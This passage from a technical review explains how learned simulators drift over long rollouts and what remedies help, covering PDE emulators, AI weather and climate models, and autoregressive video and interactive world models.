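and decodes it whenever the user needs a physical field. The usual error bound still applies, with L = 1 + ΔtL_v, where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. The real difference is that decoding errors never re-enter the rollout. The training also includes short rollouts, which probably account for part of the gain. On the Burgers equation, the relative error was less than a quarter of the best competitor's. On the chaotic KS equation it was nearly the same as an FNO's, 0.0098 against 0.0099, although the error at the final time was about half as large.

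Removing the time steps can also move the amplification into the solver's iterations. The solver in *Time Without Timesteps* (2026) finds the trajectories of coupled systems by iterating until they agree. The iteration is predicted to converge only while the coupling strength is below 1/ρ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the operator, the size of its largest eigenvalue. In one setting, the true operator has ρ ≈ 0.54, which allows a coupling of up to about 1.85. The learned operator amplified more, so its limit was lower.

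### Predicting several steps ahead

The emulator in *Hierarchical Implicit Neural Emulators* keeps the short time step but adds coarse predictions of later states. For a 256 by 256 flow, its inputs are the current state, a 32 by 32 version of the next state and an 8 by 8 version of the one after that. It outputs the next state at full resolution and new coarse predictions for the two steps after that. The coarse inputs come from the true future states during training and from the model's own earlier predictions during a rollout, where the model refines each prediction as its time step approaches.

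The idea comes from implicit solvers, which find a new state using the rate of change at that new state. The simplest implicit method, backward Euler, stays stable on decaying systems at any step size, but it also damps motion that should persist. An undamped oscillation loses 39% of its amplitude in 100 steps of a tenth of a radian each. The emulator learns its map from data instead of solving an implicit equation, so it has no such stability guarantee, though it also may not damp the motion.

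In rollouts of 200,000 steps from 100 starting states, 93% stayed stable, compared with 38% for the next best model, which received two past states and made no coarse predictions. The error also depended on the resolution of the coarse predictions. In a version with only one, the squared error at step 50 was 0.38 when the coarse prediction had half the full resolution in each direction, 0.16 at an eighth and 0.20 at a sixteenth. A finer prediction contains more detail but is harder to get right, and the network may learn to rely on it too heavily because it is always correct during training.

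A run counted as stable if its energy stayed within five standard deviations of the true mean. A flow with the right energy but too little chaos would pass this test. However, the emulator's autocorrelation over 200 steps was closer to the truth than an ordinary one-step model's, which is some evidence that the emulator is not stable because it suppresses the real dynamics.

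## What do weather and climate models show at full scale?

Global weather forecasting is the largest test so far of rollouts by learned simulators. One state of the atmosphere can contain 87 million numbers on a grid with cells a quarter of a degree wide, about 28 kilometres at the equator. Most global models train on ERA5, a record of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by fitting a numerical model to observations. They typically advance in six-hour steps, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Developers first tried longer steps and unrolled training, and later models that generate many possible futures.

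### Longer steps

*Pangu-Weather* (2022) describes four separate networks, which predict the weather 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Each forecast uses the combination that needs the fewest calls. A seven-day forecast takes seven calls to the 24-hour network, compared with 168 to the one-hour network. Accuracy fell sharply with one-hour steps and much less with 24-hour steps. The developers did not go beyond 24 hours because longer steps make the network much harder to train.

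Under this scheme, a 24-hour forecast takes one network call, but a 23-hour forecast takes six: three six-hour steps, one three-hour step and two one-hour steps. The forecast can therefore jump from one hour to the next for reasons unrelated to the weather. Each network also receives other networks' outputs as input, which it never did in training.

*A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Probabilistic Forecasting Framework for Dynamical Systems* (2026) tested this kind of chaining with eight networks that take a probability distribution as input and predict a later one, between 1 and 128 time steps ahead. The chained forecasts fluctuated, with repeated spikes in their scores, and did much worse than a single network applied repeatedly. Each network had been trained on Gaussian input distributions, but the outputs it received from the others were generally not Gaussian.

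In a comparison of weather models, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that Pangu-Weather's scheme gave good physical consistency but poor energy spectra. FengWu, which takes six-hour steps, was more accurate at short range, but its energy drifted catastrophically at long range. The models also differ in loss functions and training, so step length may not be the only cause of these differences.

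ECMWF still uses long steps for its longest rollouts. Its *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) forecasts up to six weeks ahead in 24-hour steps to limit error accumulation. A six-week forecast therefore takes 42 steps, instead of the 168 it would take with six-hour steps. (ECMWF's announcement gives the larger number as around 240, which would cover 60 days.) The model also uses a coarser grid than ECMWF's 15-day model, so its results do not isolate the effect of the longer step.

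### Unrolled training, and Aurora's replay buffer

GraphCast, a graph network from Google DeepMind, made unrolled training standard in weather forecasting. Its developers trained it on single steps, then on rollouts that grew one step at a time to 12 steps, or three days, with full backpropagation. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the most accurate operational deterministic system (one that produces a single forecast) on 90% of 1,380 targets.

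Backpropagating through a full rollout requires keeping the intermediate results of every step in memory, which becomes impractical for larger models. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) introduced Aurora, which has 1.3 billion parameters. They first trained it to predict six hours ahead, then fine-tuned it for short forecasts, and finally fine-tuned it on its own rollouts with a method that needs memory for only one step at a time.

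The method freezes the trained weights and adds low-rank adapters (LoRA). Where a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

Wx + B(Ax)

A maps the input to a short list of numbers, and B maps that list back to full size. Only A and B change during fine-tuning. If W has 1,024 rows and columns and the short list has eight entries, W contains about a million numbers, while A and B together contain 16,384. *Xaurora* (2026), which turns Aurora into a generative model, also uses adapters. In the larger of its two versions, the adapters add 2.85 million parameters, about 0.2% of Aurora's size.

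The rollouts come from a replay buffer, a store of states that the training procedure keeps updating:

1. Fill the buffer with true states and their dates.
2. Draw a state at random and let the model predict the weather six hours later.
3. Compare the prediction with the recorded weather for that time, and update the adapters using the gradient of this single step.
4. Put the prediction into the buffer, where the procedure can draw it later as a new starting state.
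5. Add new true states at regular intervals.

The buffer eventually contains states from many stages of a rollout. The model can then train on a state several days into a forecast without rerunning those days. A state of the kind Aurora uses takes up about 290 megabytes, so storing many is feasible.

This is a form of pushforward training and has the same gap in its gradient. Older versions of the model produced some of the states in the buffer, so those states may contain errors that the current model no longer makes. Slow, small updates should keep this difference small.

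Bodnar and colleagues report that Aurora beat leading numerical models on 92% of targets in ten-day forecasts at 0.1-degree resolution. Aurora also had far more pretraining data than most of its predecessors, so this result is weak evidence about the buffer's effect.

### Why these forecasts are too smooth

Both GraphCast's training and Aurora's compare a drifted forecast with the weather that actually followed, which encourages blurring, as in other chaotic systems.

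Suppose that 10 millimetres of rain will fall in one of five valleys, each equally likely. The table gives the expected error of three forecasts, summed over the valleys.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm in every valley | 80 | 16 |
| No rain anywhere | 100 | 10 |
| 10 mm in one chosen valley | 160 | 16 |

Forecasting drizzle everywhere minimises the expected squared error, even though drizzle everywhere will certainly not happen. The realistic forecast has twice the error because it is usually penalised both for predicting rain in the wrong valley and for missing it in the right one. Absolute error, which Pangu-Weather and Aurora use, does not solve the problem, because the median forecast minimises it, and here the median is no rain at all.

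Real forecasts can lose a lot of detail. A forecast's effective resolution is roughly the shortest wavelength at which it still has a realistic amount of energy. Subich and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the double penalty in data-driven weather forecasting through a modified spherical harmonic loss function*, put GraphCast's effective resolution at 1,250 kilometres, although its grid cells are about 28 kilometres wide. With a different loss function, they improved it to 160 kilometres.

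Their loss changes one term. For a wave with relative amplitude s and correlation ρ with the truth, the squared error is 1 + s² − 2sρ, as before. This can also be written as

(1 − s)² + 2s(1 − ρ)

The left-hand term penalises the wrong amplitude, and the right-hand term penalises a wave in the wrong place. Shrinking s reduces the second penalty, so squared error rewards blurring. Subich and colleagues replace the factor s in that term with one that never falls below 1. Making the wave weaker than the true one then no longer reduces the second penalty, and the loss is lowest at the true amplitude.

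Models trained on squared error still produce forecasts that are too smooth. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) presents one such model, which forecasts Swiss weather at one-kilometre resolution. It mostly matches or beats the operational numerical models, but weakens peaks and rapid variations, especially in rainfall and in wind over complex terrain.

Smooth forecasts also make poor ensembles. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Forecasters use the share of those forecasts with heavy rain, for example, as the probability of heavy rain. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson point out that smoothing makes the forecasts in an ensemble too similar, so such probabilities no longer match how often the events occur.

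### Generating possible futures

A generative model can avoid blurring because each of its forecasts only has to be one plausible outcome. GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, samples the weather 12 hours ahead from the two most recent states and repeats this step until the forecast reaches 15 days. Running it again with different noise gives another ensemble member. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe GenCast as the first learned model to clearly outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

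Diffusion is slow, because every time step needs many passes through the network. It also makes unrolled training expensive. Most newer ensemble models therefore produce each step in a single pass and train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For one quantity, such as the temperature at one place, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the value that occurred, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. For a single forecast with no spread, the score equals the absolute error.

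In training, the model usually produces two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, from the same starting state with different random noise. The "fair" estimate of the score is then

½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

This is zero if the true value lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance from the true value to the nearer forecast. The model can't place one forecast very high and the other very low, because the same network produces both from independent noise. If its spread is too wide, both forecasts will often land far from the true value on the same side, and if the spread is too narrow, the true value will often lie outside it. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that the fair version gives the same score on average for any ensemble size, so two members are enough for training.

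If one of the two forecasts is exactly right, the estimate doesn't penalize the other, however wrong it is. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which introduced ECMWF's ensemble model, therefore uses a slightly modified, "almost fair" version.

In the valley example, an ensemble whose members each put 10 millimetres of rain in a random valley has an expected CRPS of 8, compared with 10 for the best single forecast, which is no rain anywhere, so training no longer rewards blurring.

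But the score is calculated separately for each place, so it would also be 8 if a forecast gave every valley an independent 20% chance of rain. A third of that forecast's members would have no rain, and about a quarter would have rain in two or more valleys, though neither can happen in this example.

Alet and colleagues address this through the design of their model, FGN, which receives 32 random numbers per step. These numbers affect the calculations everywhere on the globe in the same way. With so little randomness, the network can't easily vary each location independently, and they suspect that modelling real weather patterns is the easiest way for it to do well everywhere at once. FGN still matched the true energy spectra of most variables out to day 15, without the loss of fine detail typical of blurred forecasts.

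FGN's developers fine-tuned it on rollouts of up to eight steps, or two days, and found this "helpful, but not essential". A smaller FGN trained only on single steps still beat GenCast on almost all measures. The ensemble score therefore seems to have contributed more than unrolling. For deterministic simulators, unrolling was often the main improvement, though those results come from different networks and tests.

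*FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports spectra that remained realistic for 60 days, the longest among these ensemble models and far beyond the range of a useful daily forecast. The model, developed by NVIDIA, was also trained on CRPS.

### How accurate the newest models are

ECMWF began running AIFS ENS, the operational version of AIFS-CRPS, in 2025 and replaced it with *AIFS ENS v2* on 12 May 2026. The same day, it stopped its experimental runs of older models, including Aurora and GraphCast. Google's current model, WeatherNext 3, was trained with the FGN method (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). It takes hourly satellite images as input as well as the usual analysis (the best estimate of the current weather), so it can start a new forecast every hour.

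The comparisons below use different variables and periods, so the percentages can't be combined. IFS is ECMWF's physics-based system.

| Model | Compared with | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS ENS v1 | IFS ensemble | Medium range | Up to 25% better for the upper air |
| FGN | GenCast | Up to 15 days | CRPS 6.5% lower on average |
| WeatherNext 3 | WeatherNext 2 (FGN) | 6 hours, sometimes 12 | Worse on some variables |
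| WeatherNext 3 | WeatherNext 2 (FGN) | Medium range | CRPS about 5% lower for the upper air |
| WeatherNext 3 | AIFS ENS v2 | First week | About 10% better for the upper air |
| AIFS-SUBS | IFS extended-range ensemble | Weeks 2 to 6 | About equal |

Rasp and colleagues estimate that the 5% improvement over WeatherNext 2 is equivalent to about six hours of lead time. A WeatherNext 3 forecast for three and a quarter days ahead is about as accurate as its predecessor's for three days. Physics-based forecasts traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade. The comparison with AIFS ENS v2 covers only six weeks in the summer of 2026, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Rasp and colleagues could not explain the weak results at six hours, but these matter little in practice because the forecast becomes available about seven hours after its nominal starting time.

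WeatherNext 3 is trained on rollouts for only 10,000 of its roughly 591,000 training steps, and the longest rollout covers eight forecast steps, or two days. Its forecasts run for 15 days, so most of each forecast is beyond the lead times covered in rollout training.

AIFS-SUBS improves on IFS more for slow weather patterns than in overall skill. It predicted the tropical cloud activity of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of storms that moves east around the tropics over several weeks, about eight days further ahead than IFS did. Its systematic biases were also much smaller, although the two systems had similar probabilistic skill overall.

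### Bonavita's criticism and the errors that remain

In the preprint *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023, revised 2024), Massimo Bonavita of ECMWF questioned whether early learned models were as good as their scores suggested. He examined Pangu-Weather forecasts started every three days over six months, and concluded that they lacked the realism and physical consistency of a physics-based model. Part of Pangu-Weather's advantage in standard scores came from these flaws. The valley example shows how this can happen, since the unrealistic drizzle has half the squared error of a realistic forecast.

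*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* seems to contradict this by rating Pangu-Weather's physical consistency as excellent. The assessments probably differ because Bonavita judged the model against a physics-based system, while the later paper ranked learned models against one another. Both found problems with fine detail.

Newer ensemble models largely avoid the smoothing for which earlier models were criticized. FGN and FourCastNet 3 improved scores while keeping realistic spectra, so good scores no longer depend on blurring. Progress has been slower for single forecasts. Clare, Hahner and colleagues describe ECMWF's new deterministic model as only "partially less smooth" than the previous one in *Implementation of AIFS v2*.

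AIFS has become more physically consistent in some respects. In the older deterministic version, vertical winds were too strong at the top of the atmosphere, and the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, did not form correctly. Version 2 produces this circulation with the right structure and strength. ECMWF attributes the ensemble model's better vertical winds to a change in the rollout. The network still predicts these winds but no longer receives its predictions of them as input, so their errors can't feed back directly. Clare and colleagues add that the more realistic circulation did not directly improve the deterministic model's scores, which supports Bonavita's view that standard scores can miss physical errors.

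Individual ensemble members contain patterns that a real atmosphere would not produce. FGN's forecasts can show a faint honeycomb that follows the mesh inside the network. In WeatherNext 3, the honeycomb is clearest in rainfall. Some of its temperature forecasts also jump every six hours, when the model starts a new step with new random numbers, and a member may be slightly too warm over the whole globe during one step and too cold during the next. Rasp and colleagues attribute these artefacts to the score, which does not measure how values at different places and times relate to each other. The honeycomb in rainfall remains visible in the ensemble mean, though less so in the median. Quantiles of the temperature forecasts are largely free of artefacts outside Antarctica.

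Developers have started to score larger areas as well. WeatherNext 3's loss for rain and cloud includes the CRPS of the global average, which reduced the bias of individual members. In the valley example, such a term would penalize members with the wrong total rainfall. But Rasp and colleagues left the term out for temperature forecasts at weather stations, because it made the honeycomb worse. AIFS ENS v2's loss covers several spatial scales.

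Distribution shift still occurs during these rollouts. In WeatherNext 3, the values at some fixed points became increasingly unrealistic as the forecast went on. Rasp and colleagues traced this to quantities with natural limits, such as cloud cover, which cannot exceed 100%, that had left the range of the training data. They now reset any value outside its limits after each step, and the problem has disappeared. This fix works because the limits are known, but it would not help with an unrealistic combination of values that are each within their limits.

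The first version of AIFS ENS developed anomalous pressures and temperatures in mountainous regions, and its temperature forecasts could become much too cold in some places after day seven. Stability can also depend on the random start of training. Alet and colleagues noticed from the average energy spectra that one of their FGN networks, trained from a different random start, produced several unstable rollouts, and they trained a replacement.

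A weather model can start a forecast outside its training distribution. When ECMWF changed the analysis that supplies the starting states, temperature forecast errors in the first version of AIFS rose by up to 20%. Fine-tuning on data from the new system removed most of this increase. Forecasts remained slightly worse in the Arctic, probably because the new data included too little winter sea ice.

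### Climate emulators

Climate emulators are judged on how long their simulations stay stable. In most tests, researchers prescribe sea surface temperatures and let the emulator calculate the atmosphere above. Those temperatures keep pulling the simulation towards a realistic climate, so the test is easier than simulating the atmosphere and ocean together.

NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for large-scale air movements with a network for processes such as clouds. In *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, Kochkov and colleagues (2024) trained the two together, gradually lengthening the rollouts from six hours to five days because long rollouts were unstable early in training. At a coarse resolution of 2.8 degrees, 22 of 37 simulations remained stable for 40 years, and these followed the observed warming. A solver in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee stability,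 though it greatly improved accuracy in List and colleagues' fluid experiments.

*ACE2* (Watt-Meyer et al., 2024) describes an emulator that has no solver and takes six-hour steps. It corrects its output so that it exactly conserves the total mass of dry air and exactly balances the moisture budget, which prevents slow drift in those totals. ACE2 remained stable over 80 simulated years, or about 117,000 steps, and reproduced the global temperature trends of the past 80 years.

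The longest of these runs covers both atmosphere and ocean. *A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation of the Observed Climate* (Cresswell-Clay et al., 2025) simulates 1,000 years of the present climate with negligible drift and no smoothing. A learned model can therefore remain stable over long runs without a conventional solver, at least while the climate stays close to the training data.

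Warming is much harder for these models because it moves the whole simulation away from their training data. When Kochkov and colleagues raised sea temperatures by one or two degrees, NeuralGCM's response resembled that of physics-based models. At four degrees it did not, and the warmer simulations also drifted. ACE2 responded unrealistically when sea temperature and carbon dioxide changed separately. A likely reason is that the two rose together in the historical record, so it contains little evidence of their separate effects.

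Clark and colleagues (2024) included warmer climates in the training data for *ACE2-SOM*, which connects ACE2 to a simple ocean. They trained it on physics-based simulations with several levels of carbon dioxide. Once the climate had settled, the model reproduced the patterns of warming and rainfall at a carbon dioxide level missing from its training. It was less reliable while the climate was changing. When carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year, the average warming near the surface was accurate, but the stratosphere made sudden, unphysical jumps. When carbon dioxide quadrupled at once, the simulated atmosphere shifted to the warmer climate far too quickly, which violated the conservation of energy.

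## Do the same remedies work for generated video and interactive world models?

Most of the remedies for physical simulators have counterparts in video generation, and the better ones keep a video watchable for about ten times the length of the training clips. The main exception is adding noise to the earlier frames, which worked well for a simulated video game but has done little for videos of arbitrary scenes.

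### How video models produce rollouts, and how the videos drift

An ordinary video diffusion model generates all the frames of a short clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. An autoregressive model generates them in order, which lets playback begin before the clip is finished and lets a user intervene. Many of the experiments use versions of one open model, the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1. A 5-second clip at 16 frames per second has 81 frames, which the model compresses to 21 latent frames. The autoregressive versions usually generate these in seven chunks of three. Each chunk starts as pure noise, which the network denoises using the text prompt and the chunks it has already generated.

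The network stores information from earlier chunks in a cache of limited size and usually discards the oldest chunks. A 50-second video takes about 67 chunks, roughly as many steps as a 15-day weather forecast.

A video model trained only on true earlier frames suffers from distribution shift, as learned physics simulators do. Video researchers call this exposure bias, and they call one-step training teacher forcing. The drift typically appears as shifting or oversaturated colours, overly smooth textures, motion that slows until the scene is nearly frozen, and faces or room layouts that gradually change.

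The accurate horizon has no meaning for most generated video, because a prompt for a cat leaping through leaves has many valid continuations, whereas a simulated fluid has one correct next state. The aim is instead a long stable horizon and consistency, so that the cat stays the same cat. Interactive world models, which generate video in response to a user's actions, fall between these cases. If a player opens a door, it has to be open in the next frames, but an enemy behind it can move in many ways.

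Most drift measures compare image quality early and late in a video. *BAgger* (Po, Chan et al., 2025) subtracts the average score of the whole video from the average score of its first fifth. *Rolling Forcing* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) uses the absolute difference between the scores of the first and last 5 seconds of a 30-second video. If quality fell steadily by 10 points over the video, the first measure would give 4 and the second 8.3, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable.

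Neither measure detects a frozen video, since a still image keeps its quality. Motion scores, in contrast, can rise when quality falls. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self Gradient Forcing* that scene jumps and deforming objects can raise a video's dynamic degree, a standard score for the amount of motion.

### Noise on the earlier frames

GameNGen, an early interactive world model, generates the game DOOM at 20 frames per second from the last 64 frames and the player's key presses. During training, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024, *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*) added Gaussian noise of random strength to those frames and gave the network the noise level as an input. Basic noise injection in physics lacks this input, which the network can use to adjust how much it relies on the frames it receives. The model keeps much of the benefit even if the noise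 level is set to zero after training.

In a test with 64-frame rollouts, image quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames, at most a second of play, when the model was trained without noise. Training with noise prevented this decline, but the rollouts still diverged from the recorded game within a few steps, mostly because small differences in movement speed added up.

GameNGen also remained convincing in much longer sessions. Human raters compared 3-second clips, taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play (6,000 to 12,000 frames), with clips of the real game and picked the real one 50% of the time. With 150 comparisons, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. The developers, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often tell the two apart within seconds.

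Diffusion Forcing, another method from 2024, gives every frame of a training video its own random noise level, so the network learns to denoise a frame whether the earlier ones are clean or noisy. But those earlier frames still come from real videos, so exposure bias remains, as *In-Context Forcing* (2026) notes. Po and colleagues trained such a model on 5-second clips and tested it on 50-second videos. Adding a little noise to the earlier frames during generation raised its drift in imaging quality from 7.34 to 12.27. In *Clean Forcing* (2026), Wang, Shin and colleagues found a smaller rise, from 11.27 to 12.05, in a similar 50-second test.

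This is probably because a colour shift changes a frame's average colour, whereas independent noise nearly cancels out in that average, as it did for total mass in the turbulence models. GameNGen had the same mismatch between noise and drift, but DOOM's colours and textures never change, so the network could learn them in training and restore them. In an arbitrary video, the correct colours aren't known in advance, so a reddish room could be an error or correctly lit by a sunset.

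### Training on the model's own videos

A recorded video is a poor target for unrolled training, because even a perfect model would soon generate something different from the recording. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to make its videos, as a group, statistically more like real ones. During training, the model generates each 5-second video in chunks, basing each new chunk on the ones it has already generated.

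In their main version, two diffusion models judge each generated video x after the addition of noise. One has learned from real videos and gives s_real(x), the direction in which x would become more probable as a real video. The other keeps training on the generator's own output and gives s_model(x), the same direction for generated videos. Training then moves the generated video along

s_real(x) − s_model(x)

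Suppose each video is described only by its brightness, x. Real videos have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while generated ones have drifted to a mean of 0.5 with the same variance. If both distributions are normal, s_real(x) = −x and s_model(x) = −(x − 0.5), so s_real − s_model is −0.5, and every video becomes darker by the same amount. If the generated videos instead had the right mean but a variance of only 0.25, the difference would be −x + 4x = 3x, which pushes values away from the mean. The loss can therefore correct a colour shift without a true continuation, and it doesn't reward blurring.

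Such losses impose only a limited penalty on a generator that produces some kinds of realistic video and leaves out others, and Po and colleagues argue that they can suppress diversity.

Huang and colleagues compared training methods on 5-second videos, generated either three latent frames at a time or one at a time, which takes three times as many steps. The table gives the total score on VBench, a standard set of tests for generated video.

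| Earlier frames in training | Loss | Three at a time | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real (teacher forcing) | Denoising | 83.58 | 80.34 |
| Real with noise (Diffusion Forcing) | Denoising | 82.95 | 77.24 |
| Real | Distribution matching | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Real with noise | Distribution matching | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| The model's own (Self Forcing) | Distribution matching | 84.31 | 84.26 |

Only Self Forcing kept its score when the number of steps tripled. The last three rows use the same loss, so training on the model's own frames explains most of the difference.

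Self Forcing doesn't always beat teacher forcing. *PhysStream* (2026) reports that its model, which generates video with controlled motion, did best with teacher forcing on five of eight measures at equal compute. Self Forcing lowered appearance consistency from 81.7 to 75.4. However, the Self Forcing version trained with fewer control inputs, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid the second diffusion model in *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling*. They simulate the video model's errors on the earlier frames and then train with an ordinary diffusion loss. This method needs no teacher model and works from the start of training.

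Removing exposure bias may not remove all drift. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites cases where colour shift and blurring remained after researchers closed the gap between training and use. In physics, amplified errors can also cause drift without any distribution shift.

### Past the training window

Self Forcing trains on seven chunks, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality declines in substantially longer videos. In *Relax Forcing*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the decline with 128 prompts, using scores averaged over each video.

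| Method | Imaging quality, 30 s | Imaging quality, 60 s | Dynamic degree, 30 s | Dynamic degree, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 68.58 | 66.33 | 36.62 | 31.98 |
| Rolling Forcing | 70.73 | 70.72 | 32.71 | 32.50 |
| Relax Forcing | 68.50 | 68.66 | 65.67 | 66.49 |

Self Forcing's imaging quality falls to an average of about 64.1 in the second half of a 60-second video, assuming the first half is as good as a 30-second video. Rolling Forcing and Relax Forcing show no such decline.

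Rolling Forcing denoises five chunks together, each noisier than the one before. Each pass of the network lowers the noise in all five and finishes the oldest, and then a new chunk of pure noise joins the end. The chunks influence each other in both directions, so a later chunk can correct an earlier one that isn't finished. The method also keeps the first chunk in the cache permanently, as a reference for colour and appearance. Such permanent frames are called an attention sink.

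Liu, Hu and colleagues trained the model on clips of about 5 seconds and tested it on 30-second videos. Its drift was 0.01, compared with 1.66 for Self Forcing. In their examples, quality also held for two minutes. The permanent first chunk seems to matter more than the moving window. Without the first chunk, drift rose to 4.63, higher than Self Forcing's. Drift was 0.89 in a version that never used the window but presumably kept the first chunk.

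A permanent reference can also limit motion if it contains too many frames. Relax Forcing changes only the cache of an already trained Self Forcing model, and Zhao and colleagues varied how many early frames the cache kept. Dynamic degree, a measure of motion, was 54.9 with no early frames, 65.6 with two and 58.6 with three. The best cache held four latent frames: two from the beginning, one from the middle and one recent. Human raters preferred Relax Forcing to Self Forcing 83.2% of the time, but preferred it to Rolling Forcing only 52.5% of the time, although Relax Forcing's motion score was about twice as high as Rolling Forcing's.

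Zhuang and colleagues trace part of the decline to how Self Forcing handles gradients. It cuts the gradient between chunks to save memory, so training can't use errors in later chunks to adjust what the network stores about earlier ones. Self Gradient Forcing adds a second pass. The first pass generates the video as before, without gradients. In the second, the network stores the finished chunks in the cache again and predicts all chunks in parallel, so training can use a later chunk's error to adjust how the network stores an earlier chunk. The generated chunks stay fixed, so this restores only part of the full gradient.

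The two methods were trained on 5-second videos and compared at 60 and 240 seconds. Within each comparison, both used the same starting network, prompts and random seeds. In one comparison at 240 seconds, Self Gradient Forcing raised subject consistency from 0.946 to 0.975 and background consistency from 0.944 to 0.970. The gain varied widely with the starting network and the chunk size, and in another comparison it was only 0.003 for subject and 0.002 for background. Human raters preferred Self Gradient Forcing in all ten comparisons, by 34 to 49 percentage points at 240 seconds.

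### Learning to correct drifted videos

DAgger needs an expert to label the states a learner reaches, but no expert can draw the right continuation of a degraded video. Po and colleagues get a continuation by playing the model's rollouts backwards. In each rollout, the first chunk is real and the next six get gradually worse, so the reversed video starts degraded and recovers. They give the model the four most degraded chunks as context and train it to generate the other three, ending with the real one. They also specify in the prompt that the video runs in reverse.

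Each round added 27,000 reversed rollouts to an initial set of 55,000 real clips, then retrained the model from the same starting point. All clips lasted 5 seconds, and all test videos lasted 50 seconds. Drift in imaging quality was 7.34 before the first round, 11.83 after it, 5.92 after the second and 3.57 after the third. After the first round, the model had overcorrected and its colours were too pale. Later rounds fixed this, probably because they included rollouts with the new error.

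Training on reversed recordings would rarely work for physics simulators. Viscosity smooths a flow over time, so a reversed recording of a viscous fluid violates the laws the model is supposed to learn. A video model trained on reversed clips may also learn some impossible motion, such as water rising into a jug, but the prompt at least labels it as reversed.

Clean Forcing leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction. Wang and colleagues first measured what a degraded history does to a single prediction. They gave the network the same noisy chunk z twice, with a clean history and with one the model had generated, and compared the velocities v that it predicted for denoising:

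gap = v(z, clean history) − v(z, generated history)

About 95% of the gap's squared size stayed the same when the random noise changed. The gap is therefore mostly systematic error, which a network can learn to predict.

The correction consists of low-rank adapters with 5.9 million parameters, 0.4% of the model's size. It first learns to close the gap on the original model's rollouts. Wang and colleagues then generate new rollouts with the correction active, as in DAgger, and penalise the error that each corrected chunk causes in the next one. The clean histories can be 5-second clips that the same network generates in one piece, which avoids autoregressive drift. The full version uses 300 of these and 40 real clips of about 12 seconds. The correction adds no computation during generation once it is merged into the model's weights.

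The next table shows their results on 50-second videos for 128 prompts. Drift is again the first fifth minus the average, this time of scores from MUSIQ, a neural network that rates image quality. SkyReels-V2 is a publicly released model that uses Diffusion Forcing.

| Method | Drift | Average quality | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.27 | 44.8 | 29.7 |
| Clean Forcing, no real clips | 1.65 | 66.9 | 48.4 |
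| Clean Forcing, 40 real clips | −0.16 | 67.0 | 49.2 |
| Self Forcing | 1.08 | 69.3 | 39.8 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 1.00 | 61.5 | 50.8 |

The original model had been only lightly trained for autoregressive use, so there was a lot to correct. The method also reduced drift in an independently trained model, from 11.99 to 2.80. A version of Wan2.1 with 14 billion parameters drifted too, and the method reduced its drift from 15.65 to 0.97 on a smaller set of prompts.

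Human judgments suggest that the drift score misses a lot. Self Forcing and SkyReels-V2 have almost the same drift in the table, but raters who compared the last 10 seconds of the videos preferred Clean Forcing to Self Forcing 84% of the time and to SkyReels-V2 only 43% of the time. The ranking also depends on the test. Liu, Hu and colleagues measured a drift of 5.59 for SkyReels-V2 at 30 seconds, more than three times Self Forcing's.

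Lower drift generally came with less change in the scene. Wang and colleagues compared the opening of each video with its last fifth and found that their stronger corrections kept the two more alike. They suspect that the clean reference clips bias the correction toward still scenes, because many of the clips change little in 5 seconds. Self Forcing was an exception, with scenes that developed further at a similarly low drift.

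The correction raised drift from 1.08 to 8.3 on Self Forcing's own model. The gap there was about ten times smaller and less systematic, so even small mistakes in the learned correction could do more harm than the error it was meant to remove.

### Drift and forgetting

An interactive world model can also fail without any loss of image quality. GameNGen receives just over 3 seconds of history. If a player leaves a room and returns a minute later, the model has no record of what was there and may generate a different but equally sharp room. This failure is forgetting rather than drift. The rater test could hardly detect it because each clip lasted only 3 seconds.

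GameNGen keeps some information, such as health and ammunition, for longer because it is visible on the screen. The model infers the rest. For example, Valevski and colleagues note that if a player keeps shooting at nothing, the model may produce an enemy, because the player in the training data usually shot when enemies were present.

Physical simulators mostly avoid this problem because the complete state of a fluid contains everything needed to predict the next state, whereas a video frame doesn't show what is behind the camera.

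The restart test from physics can separate drift from forgetting. Replacing the generated recent frames with true ones removes accumulated drift, but anything that happened before those frames is still missing. A changing face isn't necessarily a case of forgetting. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, Self Forcing's characters changed even though the opening latent frames stayed in the cache throughout.

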